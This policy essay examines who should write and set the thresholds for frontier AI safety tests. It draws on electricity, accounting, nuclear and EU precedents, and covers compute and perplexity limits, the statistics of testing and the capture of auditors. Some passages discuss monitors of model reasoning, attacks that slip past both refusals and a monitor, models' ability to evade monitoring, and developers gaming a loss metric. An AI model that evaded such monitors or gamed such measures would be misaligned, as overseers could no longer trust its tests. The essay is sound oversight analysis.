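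So just over a third of the voters could stop NERC from obeying its regulator. In March 2010 FERC ordered NERC to change its rules. NERC and several trade associations protested that FERC was trying to dictate the content of standards, which Congress had left to the industry. They also feared for NERC's standing in Canada, where utilities follow its standards too. FERC denied that it wanted to write the standards and said NERC could choose a different technical solution if it worked equally well and came with a proper analysis, but could not decline to respond.

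NERC's new rule, Section 321, lets its board bypass a failed vote. The board can order a new ballot in which "no" votes without written reasons do not count against the draft, and it can consider a draft that wins only 60%. If that fails, it can have NERC's committee or staff write a standard, then approve it after a 45-day comment period. FERC accepted the rule in March 2011, four years after its original directive, and NERC still had 90 days to supply the missing requirement.

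The board has since needed this power for a more serious problem. According to NERC's *Statement on February FERC Open Meeting*, freezing weather caused widespread blackouts in Texas and neighbouring states in February 2021, and investigators recommended changes that led to several new standards. An early version of the standard on protecting power stations from the cold let owners leave out some generators, and FERC told NERC that such exclusions should be "the exception and not the rule". In June 2024 FERC approved a second version but demanded further changes by March 2025.

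The industry rejected the draft, which won 44.54% of the vote, only about two percentage points more than in the previous ballot, according to NERC. In January 2025 the board invoked Section 321. RTO Insider's *NERC Board Invokes Section 321 Authority for Cold Weather Standard* (2025) noted that the board had sidestepped the normal process for the standard before. Under the new version, owners of generating units that enter service from October 2027 must meet the tougher requirements or declare why they cannot. They can no longer fix cold-weather problems later under a plan. NERC filed the standard in April, and FERC approved it that September in its *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-3 and Directing Data Collection* (2025).

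The electricity model works in that FERC got a cold-weather standard that most of the industry's weighted vote had opposed. It works largely because FERC can set deadlines and NERC's board can overrule its members. An AI body without those powers would be easier to block than NERC was, because it would have so few members. If five developers voted under a two-thirds rule, for example, any two could stop a draft.

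Time is a bigger problem. Power lines last for decades, so a four-year argument about them is harmful but tolerable, but several generations of AI models come out in four years. An AI regulator that copied FERC would need deadlines measured in weeks, and a temporary protocol ready in case the drafters missed them.

### Independent drafting: accounting

In the US, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private nonprofit, sets the standards for how companies must measure profits, debts and other items in their accounts. The companies that follow these standards do not vote on them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, can legally treat the standards as binding on listed companies. *Financial Assurance*, published by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), explains that the SEC can recognise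 a standard-setter only if it meets certain criteria, including the need to keep standards current as business changes.

FASB once relied on sales of its publications and on voluntary contributions, many from accounting firms and companies. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 replaced the contributions with a compulsory annual fee on listed companies, roughly proportional to their market value. The same law created the PCAOB, which oversees auditors, and funded it with a similar fee.

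FASB would fail a test that barred all industry money from the people who write standards, because its funding comes from the companies whose accounts it governs. Yet the fee is compulsory, so a company that dislikes a new rule cannot reduce its payment in protest. This removes most of the risk that a funder will threaten to leave, whatever the source of the money.

A long fight over stock options gives some idea of how much the fee helped. In the early 1990s FASB proposed that companies count the options they gave employees as an expense, which would have reduced reported profits. Companies were furious, and in 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 to urge FASB to drop the idea. FASB then required companies only to disclose the cost in their notes. In 2004, with the fee in place, FASB adopted the rule even though the House of Representatives had voted to restrict it. The fee does not fully explain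 the different outcome, because Enron's collapse had also made it harder for politicians to defend flattering accounts.

A fee does not protect a board from politicians either. In March 2009, during the financial crisis, members of Congress demanded that FASB relax its rules requiring banks to value assets at market prices, which were then very low. The board eased its guidance about three weeks later.

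A ban on all industry money therefore goes too far, though a ban on voluntary industry money is easier to defend. Thousands of companies share FASB's fee, but perhaps half a dozen developers would pay an AI levy. If one of them supplied 40% of the money, its business troubles could cause a budget crisis for the board, and it would have good reason to lobby Congress for a lower rate. Fixing the payment formula in law for several years would help.

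The law professor Stavros Gadinis wants to copy the accounting arrangement. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues that developers already have safety frameworks and internal reviews, but nobody independent checks whether they followed them. He proposes a written standard that frontier developers must satisfy and auditors would verify.

His model is the international counterpart of FASB. In 1973 accountants' professional bodies set up a committee in London to write standards, and they ran it themselves for a quarter of a century. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001 a new board replaced it. The board's full-time members gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of public authorities gained a veto over who could sit on the board, but no say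 over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

Gadinis prefers this to a federal agency because of *Trump v. Slaughter*, a June 2026 Supreme Court decision. On his reading, the decision leaves every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House, so a president could rewrite an agency's tests by replacing its leaders.

His history also reveals a gap in the plan. The club reformed because a powerful public regulator would not accept its rules otherwise, and no agency has that power over AI developers today. If Congress created one, the president would presumably control it too, and could threaten to withdraw recognition from a board whose tests were inconvenient. Independence would protect the drafters from daily instructions but not from that threat. Still, the plan has an advantage, because a fight over recognition would be harder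 to hide than a change to an agency's test procedure.

Accounting is also only a partial model, because FASB decides how a company must calculate its profit but not how much profit is enough. A similar board for AI would be well suited to writing protocols but less clearly suited to setting pass marks. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) proposes such a board to set auditing methods and revise them continually as the technology changes.

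### How Europe writes AI standards

The EU's AI Act sets general requirements for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and leaves the detail to "harmonised standards". Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write most of these standards through committees of experts from across Europe. If the European Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it, authorities presume that a company following it meets the corresponding legal requirements.

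The committees have been slow. In 2023 the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025, and CEN and CENELEC missed the date. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, some of which were due to apply in August 2026. They would then apply by December 2027 at the latest, or by August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In July 2026, Cofone wrote in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* that the bodies responsible for AI standards on both sides of the Atlantic had mostly not yet produced them.

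Hennessy and Mügge studied the Commission's dealings with the standards organisations in *European standardization in flux* (2026), using documents, observation of events and ten interviews. The Commission can withdraw an organisation's authority, cut or increase its funding, or send its own people into meetings. In AI, it admits to having intervened in exceptional ways by taking an active part in working groups, especially on fundamental rights. Hennessy and Mügge warn that this may damage the legitimacy of European standard-setting as a whole. The AI Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards arrive late or prove inadequate, a fallback that FERC lacks.

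The EU used a Code of Practice for general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier models. The AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and roughly a thousand companies, academics and other participants could comment. Work began at the end of September 2024. The experts missed their May 2025 deadline but published the final text on 10 July. Signing is voluntary, though developers that do not sign must find another way to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

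That chapter requires developers of the riskiest models to use qualified, independent external evaluators as well as their own testers, with two exceptions. The first applies if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. The second applies if the developer searched early and could not find a suitable evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because qualified evaluators are scarce, the second exception could matter a good deal.

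The code took about nine months, while the committees were still working after three years. Its expert chairs could read the comments and settle on a text, whereas a standards committee has to negotiate until most of its members agree. The code is also less detailed. It calls for testers to draw out a model's abilities as well as realistic attackers could, but does not set a number of attempts or a budget. Developers therefore largely decide how strict the testing is, and the AI Office can challenge their choices.

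### Government as the drafter

A public testing institute could write the missing detail. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that these institutes are well placed to help because they have technical staff, a public mandate and the ability to bring companies together. It considers three possible groups of countries for the work, one of which would add China to a US-led group. The British institute has already begun writing guidance. In October, Daws (2026) reported in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* on its technical advice about gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate models.

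Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposes that the federal government hold every covered developer's safety framework to minimum standards. Developers could still write their own procedures, but they could not decide for themselves whether those procedures were adequate.

The American testing centre is currently a poor candidate to draft such standards because it still had no permanent leader in November. It is also part of the Commerce Department, so Gadinis's concern about presidential control fully applies to it.

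### Private standards and the democratic objection

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, make the fullest case for leaving the work to private standards organisations. They do not claim that this is ideal. An ideal system would be expert, fast, effective and democratically accountable, but these qualities conflict, because the procedures that make rule-making accountable also slow it down. Following the economist Harold Demsetz, they warn against rejecting a workable arrangement because it falls short of an unattainable one. They argue that private standard-setting should instead be compared with government regulation as it actually operates.

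Mueller and Yoo argue that private standards do well in that comparison. The people closest to the technology write them and can revise them quickly. Companies can try competing standards and keep the ones that work, and a standard can apply across borders without a treaty. Mueller and Yoo point to the internet, mobile networks and encryption, which private standards have governed successfully for decades.

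Those successes may not carry over to safety tests. Phone makers follow networking standards because a phone that ignores them cannot connect, but a developer that ignores a demanding test for biological risk still has a working product, and it reaches customers sooner. Mueller and Yoo recognise that voluntary standards can lead to a race to the bottom, and they look to careful design and government support to prevent it. The record of the European committees also gives little support to the claim about speed.

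The democratic objection would hold even if the committees were quick and free of industry influence. Hennessy and Mügge point out that delegation assumes a neat division between political and technical questions. A committee that defines automated discrimination, or decides when a system is safe, is choosing which harms people must put up with, and the people affected did not elect it. Mueller and Yoo accept that private standard-setting may have a democratic deficit, but they think open procedures, with seats for civil society and academics as well as companies, can reduce it. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) similarly recommends that the G7 governments accept a proposal from AI executives, provided that government and civil society join the process and the results are enforceable.

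Committee seats help only organizations that can afford to fill them. A large developer can send several engineers to every meeting for years, but most charities cannot. It would be more effective for a public authority to decide the few questions that determine how strict a protocol is, such as how capable an attacker testers should assume, and to publish its reasons. Engineers could settle the rest. People would still disagree about which questions the authority should decide. In the dispute over power lines, the industry said FERC's requirement was about commerce, FERC said it was about reliability, and they were still arguing three years later.

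## Setting the thresholds

A threshold combines a measurement with a judgement. In one method the Frontier Model Forum describes, novices attempt a simulation of the main steps in a biological attack, with and without a model's help, and testers compare the success rates. Suppose 10% succeed alone and 25% succeed with the model. Biologists and statisticians can assess how reliable that 15-point difference is, but their training doesn't equip them to decide whether it is more risk than the public should have to bear.

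At present developers usually decide both how much harm is tolerable and which test result corresponds to it. The forum explains that their safety frameworks specify in advance which capabilities would pose "intolerable levels of risk" without enough safeguards. A developer may be the best judge of what its model can do, but it has no authority to accept a risk of death on behalf of strangers. A legislature, or an agency acting under a statute, has that authority but could easily pick a number that no test can check. A sensible division is for the public authority to state how much harm is tolerable and for experts to translate that into a test result and publish the translation so that others can dispute it.

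### Scope thresholds

Scope thresholds need less moral judgement, because a developer that crosses one usually only has to do paperwork and tests. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a requirement President Trump revoked in January 2025. California later used the same figure.

| Rule | Line | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
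| EU AI Act | Presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. It can also designate a model below the line, and a developer can contest the presumption |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning | The legislature, with yearly recommendations from the state's technology department |
| US executive order of June 2026 | No computation figure; classified cyber tests | The director of the NSA decides model by model |

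The 10²⁶-operation threshold is out of date. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, says the company used fewer operations than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, that the total includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. A reply there pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to exceed the threshold.

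Early in 2025, Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model, but that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025). Many of those later models were far more capable but still stayed under the 10²⁶ threshold. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had warned that laws assumed capability came from ever larger pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers were already turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

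A threshold based on training computation can become outdated within a few years. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁶ ÷ 27, or about 4 × 10²⁴, in three years. Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would therefore keep models with that ability covered for about two more years. The threshold can also cover too many models, because computation keeps getting cheaper and more companies can afford to train large models that are no longer remarkable.

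Anthropic has wanted the lower threshold since June 2026. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish argued in December that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone would miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026, in Chinese). He said it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes it trains models more efficiently. That makes it harder to dismiss the proposal as an attempt to burden competitors.

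David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, made roughly that objection. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that 10²⁵ is about a hundred times below the leading models, so the rule would raise costs for smaller developers and help the richest ones. Anthropic's figures, released four days later, undercut his claim about the size of the gap. If some leading models take less than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold of 10²⁵ is less than ten times below them.

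The second half depends on a detail that the reports describe differently. 新浪科技's *Anthropic 万字长文* (2026), also in Chinese, describes a test that a company meets if it exceeds 10²⁵ operations *or* has more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. IT之家 describes the lower threshold as applying to the models of large developers, which suggests that a company must be large *and* exceed it. Under the second version, a start-up that trains one big model has no obligations, and most of Sacks's objection no longer applies.

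Rules based on a company's size also have a gap, since a small company can release a dangerous model. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the design choices California still faces as it puts SB 53 into effect.

A computation threshold is probably best used as a first filter, as Anderljung and colleagues proposed. If crossing it only obliges a developer to notify a public body and put the model through a short test, the threshold can be low, because a harmless model that crosses it creates little extra work. The test result can then determine which models face the more demanding duties.

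### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

Twelve companies published safety frameworks after a summit in Seoul in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored three groups of criteria and another scored the fourth, from 0% if a framework did not mention a practice to 100% if its treatment was exemplary. Two other researchers then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

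The "risk analysis and evaluation" criteria matter most here. They cover how much risk a company will accept and which test results oblige it to add safeguards.

| Company | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
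| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 17% |

A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve companies had adopted on each criterion would score 75% on governance but only 28% on risk analysis and evaluation. Good models for governance exist, but most companies have not used them. There are hardly any good models for thresholds. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most frameworks say only that the company "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or will act "as appropriate".

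These scores measure how clearly companies commit themselves, not how safe they are. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could define its thresholds precisely, score well, and still set them too high to catch anything. They also scored against a deliberately ambitious standard and assessed a version of Anthropic's framework that the company replaced in February 2026. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The scores are still good evidence that an outsider usually cannot tell from a framework what result would stop a release.

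Several of the companies measure risk relative to their competitors. This is reasonable because if another developer's model already gives attackers a certain ability, holding back a similar model does little to protect anybody. But each release can raise the baseline for the next. If each new release may add 10% to the risk that earlier models already pose, ten releases can multiply that risk by about 2.6 (1.1¹⁰) without any developer breaking its rule. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies could collectively weaken their standards in this way.

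Developers have also loosened their own rules, and three changes are easy to date.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that it could relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would change the risks the world already faced. It promised to confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment publicly and make sure the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

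Stelling and colleagues found that xAI's final framework, published in August 2025, omitted specific capability thresholds that had appeared in the draft. A month earlier, xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. The timing does not prove that xAI dropped the thresholds because of those results. Stelling and colleagues complain more generally that companies often revise frameworks without logging the changes and the reasons for them, so outsiders struggle to distinguish a sensible update from a retreat.

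In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train a more capable model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Its reason, the pace of its competitors, is similar to OpenAI's.

Some revisions are bound to be right, because companies wrote their early thresholds before anyone knew how dangerous abilities would show up in tests. But competition gives companies a reason to loosen a threshold even when the evidence about danger has not changed. A developer that cites competition is admitting that it cannot keep to its threshold alone, which is probably the best argument for having someone else set it.

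Developers have also tried to influence the thresholds governments set. In October 2026, Politico obtained Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

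SB 53 uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk. But the figures set a threshold for severity and not for probability, and almost any capable model has a tiny chance of contributing to 50 deaths. An official applying such a rule would need to know whether to act at a chance of one in ten or one in a million, and a developer's lawyers would argue for one in ten.

### Perplexity as a shared limit

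In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of threshold in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Log-perplexity, which researchers also call the pretraining loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower figure means better prediction. If a model typically gives the right token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity is −ln(0.5), or about 0.69.

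Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until researchers had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning that a model writes as it works. He expects new and unpredictable abilities when log-perplexity reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70.

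The measure tracks general ability in a single number, whereas a test for one danger can miss another that nobody thought of. The measure can also reveal a change in the pace of progress. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line to OpenAI's figures for its models since GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had measured on its own code that it kept out of training. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the old rate, a developer would have taken eleven months to cross the window that Pachocki describes, but at the new rate it would take less than seven weeks. The people who set such a limit would therefore have to agree on it, and on the milestone, well ahead of time.

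Kaplan welcomed the proposal but raised three objections to using loss as a limit, which 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets out in Chinese.

Pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a composite measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights GPT-4o and o3, which had similar losses but scored 22 points apart.

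Kaplan also argued that the measure is easy to game. A developer could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable, with almost no downside for itself. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick, but might miss a subtler one without reading the training code and data, and perhaps training the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities.

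His last objection was that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of environments and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Developers' figures are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700. If one developer divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.54, and the second model is apparently far past the limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove the discrepancy.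 Larsen and colleagues think a third party could quite easily create a shared set of test texts.

They support the proposal anyway, as a first standard that others could improve. They worry more that developers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, then leap ahead when somebody relaxed or broke it. They also note that Pachocki does not say who would decide whether a developer had crossed the line. The same person or body would presumably have to decide whether researchers had reached the milestone, which is a judgement about acceptable risk rather than a measurement.

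Kaplan would keep loss but add three other measures: a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These sound closer to the actual dangers, but they are not obviously easier for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but a regulator using the speed-up as a threshold would need a legal right to see the removed evidence.

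Each company also knows roughly how its own models would score on each measure, and nobody outside the company does. This is a reason for someone else to make the final choice, even if both companies are arguing in good faith, as seems likely.

### Thresholds set by public bodies

After Three Mile Island, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, had to decide how safe nuclear plants had to be. It held public workshops in 1981, published draft goals for comment in 1982, tried them out from 1983 and adopted them in August 1986 in a policy statement, *Safety Goals for the Operations of Nuclear Power Plants*.

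The first goal is that, for an average person living near a plant, the risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. The second is that the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. Americans' yearly risk of accidental death was then about 5 in 10,000, so the first goal limits the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident to about 5 in 10 million a year.

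Engineers cannot design a valve to meet a goal like that, so the NRC also uses a technical benchmark, which is that serious damage to a reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. The United States has about 94 power reactors. If each were at the benchmark, the country could expect 94 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0094 such accidents a year, or roughly one a century.

The two numbers separate judgement from measurement fairly well. A citizen with no engineering knowledge can argue that 0.1% is too high, and an engineer can argue that a rate of one core-damage accident in 10,000 years does not guarantee 0.1% without having a view on whether 0.1% is right. The commissioners who chose the figure were presidential appointees confirmed by the Senate, and they gave the public several years to object. The NRC uses the goals to judge whether its rules as a whole are strict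 enough, and does not make them a condition of each plant's licence.

China has published numerical thresholds for AI. Companies that offer generative AI services to the public must assess them for safety, and in February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee set out how in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (TC260-003). The document lists 31 risks and requires a company to build three banks of test questions. A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654, took effect in November 2025.

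| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample per test | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The last row is a good idea that other regulators could copy. Without it, a developer could pass the refusal test with a model that refuses nearly everything.

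The standard also has two large limitations as a precedent. First, a public body sets the pass rate, but the company writes its own questions and so controls much of the test's difficulty. The earlier example of a model that scored 12% has the same weakness, because the number of attempts decided whether it passed. Second, a government with the legal authority to set a threshold can use it to protect itself. The first category of risk on the standard's list, content that violates "core socialist values", includes incitement to subvert state power. The NRC's goals are easier to defend because they refer to the deaths of people near the plant, and those people could comment on them.

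### What a threshold costs to prove

Whoever sets an admission threshold also decides how much testing a developer or evaluator must pay for. Suppose Alder's developer adds safeguards to stop the model from helping with biological weapons, and the threshold is an attack success rate below 1%. Even if all of the testers' independent attempts fail, the safeguards could still miss the threshold, because an attack that works 1% of the time often fails many times in a row.

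If the true success rate is p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3/n.

Reversing this calculation gives the number of attempts the testers need. The table uses an illustrative cost of $2,000 per attempt by a skilled tester.

| Threshold | Attempts needed if none succeeds | Attempts needed if one succeeds | Cost if none succeeds |
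|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 30 | about 46 | $60,000 |
| 1% | about 300 | about 470 | $600,000 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | $6 million |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | $60 million |

Changing the threshold in a rule from 1% to 0.1% is easy, but it multiplies the cost of testing by ten. At $6 million, testing one model for one danger would use 40% of the US government testing centre's $15 million yearly budget. Automated attempts cost far less, but testers may not learn much from them about what a patient human expert could do.

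Who has to prove that the rate is above or below the threshold matters as much as the number. Suppose testers can make only 100 attempts and none succeeds, so the upper bound is 3%. If the developer must show that the rate is below 1%, it cannot release Alder. If the evaluator must show that the rate is above 1%, the developer can release it. China's standard requires no margin for chance, so a model that answers exactly 15 of 300 forbidden questions meets the 5% limit, although its true rate could be above 7%.

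Putting the burden on the developer also has a drawback, because it can block acceptable models. If a model's true rate is 0.5%, comfortably below the threshold, its chance of getting through 300 attempts without a success is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%, so the rule would block it almost four times in five. A fairer rule would allow a few successes in a larger test, which would be even more expensive.

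The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but they rarely are. Suppose a developer reports no successes in 300 attempts, but its testers tried only 30 different attacks, ten times each. If repeated tries of the same attack tend to give the same result, later tries add little information. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tries per attack and ρ runs from 0, when the tries are unrelated, to 1, when they always agree. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 300 attempts provide only as much evidence as about 55 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 5.5%.

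Developers have often relied on an argument that is easier to support, which is that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous whatever an attacker does. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that companies justify releases partly by such upper bounds on capability, and warns that the tests able to provide them are running out. A model that solves nearly every problem in a test has shown the ability the test measures, so its developer has to rely on safeguards instead, and evidence that safeguards work is harder to produce.

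Direct testing takes too long to show that a disaster is very rare. To confirm the NRC's benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years from operating experience alone, the United States would need about 30,000 reactor-years without such an accident, or about 320 years with today's reactors. Nuclear engineers instead estimate how often each pump, valve and power supply fails, then calculate how often enough of them would fail together to damage the core.

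AI developers can do something similar. If attackers get past a model's refusals less than 1% of the time, and a separate monitor misses less than 1% of attacks, fewer than one attack in 10,000 should succeed. Testers could check each layer with about 300 attempts, a total of 600 instead of 30,000. But multiplying the two rates is valid only if the monitor catches attacks that get past the refusals as reliably as it catches others. A disguise that gets a request past the model may also get it past the monitor, and the true figure could then be close to one in 100. Testers can find out only by running the monitor on attacks that have already got past the refusals, and at a 1% success rate they would need about 30,000 attempts to collect 300 of those.

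## What happens when the inspected company chooses and pays the inspector

The calculations so far assume that testers report what they find. A developer that picks its testers, pays them and decides whether to hire them again gives them a reason to report something milder. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that in every market for outside audits they knew of, the audited party hires the auditor directly.

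### Four ways to get a favourable report

A company can shop around for a lenient inspector. This works even if everyone is honest, because inspectors make mistakes and some are less thorough than others.

Even if the company never shops around, its inspector may worry that a bad report will end the contract, and so may soften the wording or give the company the benefit of the doubt when a result is close.

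The inspector may also want to sell the client other services, which can be worth more than the inspection. In the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors also worked as environmental consultants. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013) reports that factories choosing their own auditors paid an average of about 23,000 rupees for an audit. In 2010, 44% of these factories also hired a consultant, for an average of about 34,000 rupees.

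Finally, the company may control what the public sees. An accurate report can still mislead if the company publishes only the flattering parts. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, give the example of HireVue, which sells AI hiring software and managed the publication of an audit it had commissioned from the consultancy ORCAA.

A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing about the others. For example, assigning inspectors at random keeps a company from shopping for a lenient one, but the assigned inspector can still hope to sell that company advice.

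### Shopping among five evaluators

Suppose Alder is unsafe, and each of five evaluators independently has a 10% chance of passing it by mistake. All five will fail it with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A developer that can try all five and use only the best result therefore gets a pass with probability

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41.

With two evaluators the chance would be 19%, and with ten it would be 65%.

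Shopping for an evaluator also makes every certificate less informative. Suppose one model in five is unsafe, and evaluators pass a safe model 90% of the time and an unsafe one 10% of the time. If each developer uses one evaluator, about 2.7% of the models that pass are unsafe. If each developer can try five, the figure is about 9.3%. A regulator who sees only the certificate cannot tell how many evaluators the developer tried.

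A developer that knows which evaluator is most lenient can improve an unsafe model's chance of passing without paying for repeated tests. Suppose one of five evaluators passes 40% of unsafe models and the other four pass 2.5% each. An unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing if its evaluator is assigned at random, but a 40% chance if the developer chooses the lenient one.

The 41% figure depends on evaluators making independent mistakes. If all five follow the same protocol and it misses a danger, they will tend to pass or fail the model together, so the developer gains little by trying all of them. A common protocol therefore limits shopping for a lenient evaluator, but any flaw in it affects every evaluator.

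### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat's High Court introduced pollution audits in 1996 because government inspections did not seem to be working. Factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year, took samples and reported to the state's pollution board. The board could strike off an auditor for filing a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

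Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but properly auditing a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors often reported measurements they had not taken.

With the board's help, they ran a two-year experiment, in 2009 and 2010, on all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. A control group of 240 plants went on hiring their own auditors. The other 233 received a package of changes:

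- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced backchecks of a random 20% of the auditor's readings. They measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

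Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of control plants without warning the auditors there. Auditors at these plants had reported that 93% of readings for particulates, the fine particles in boiler smoke, were within the legal limit. In the backchecks, 59% were above it. Many of the auditors' figures were just under the limit, where they would look compliant without attracting attention.

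| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
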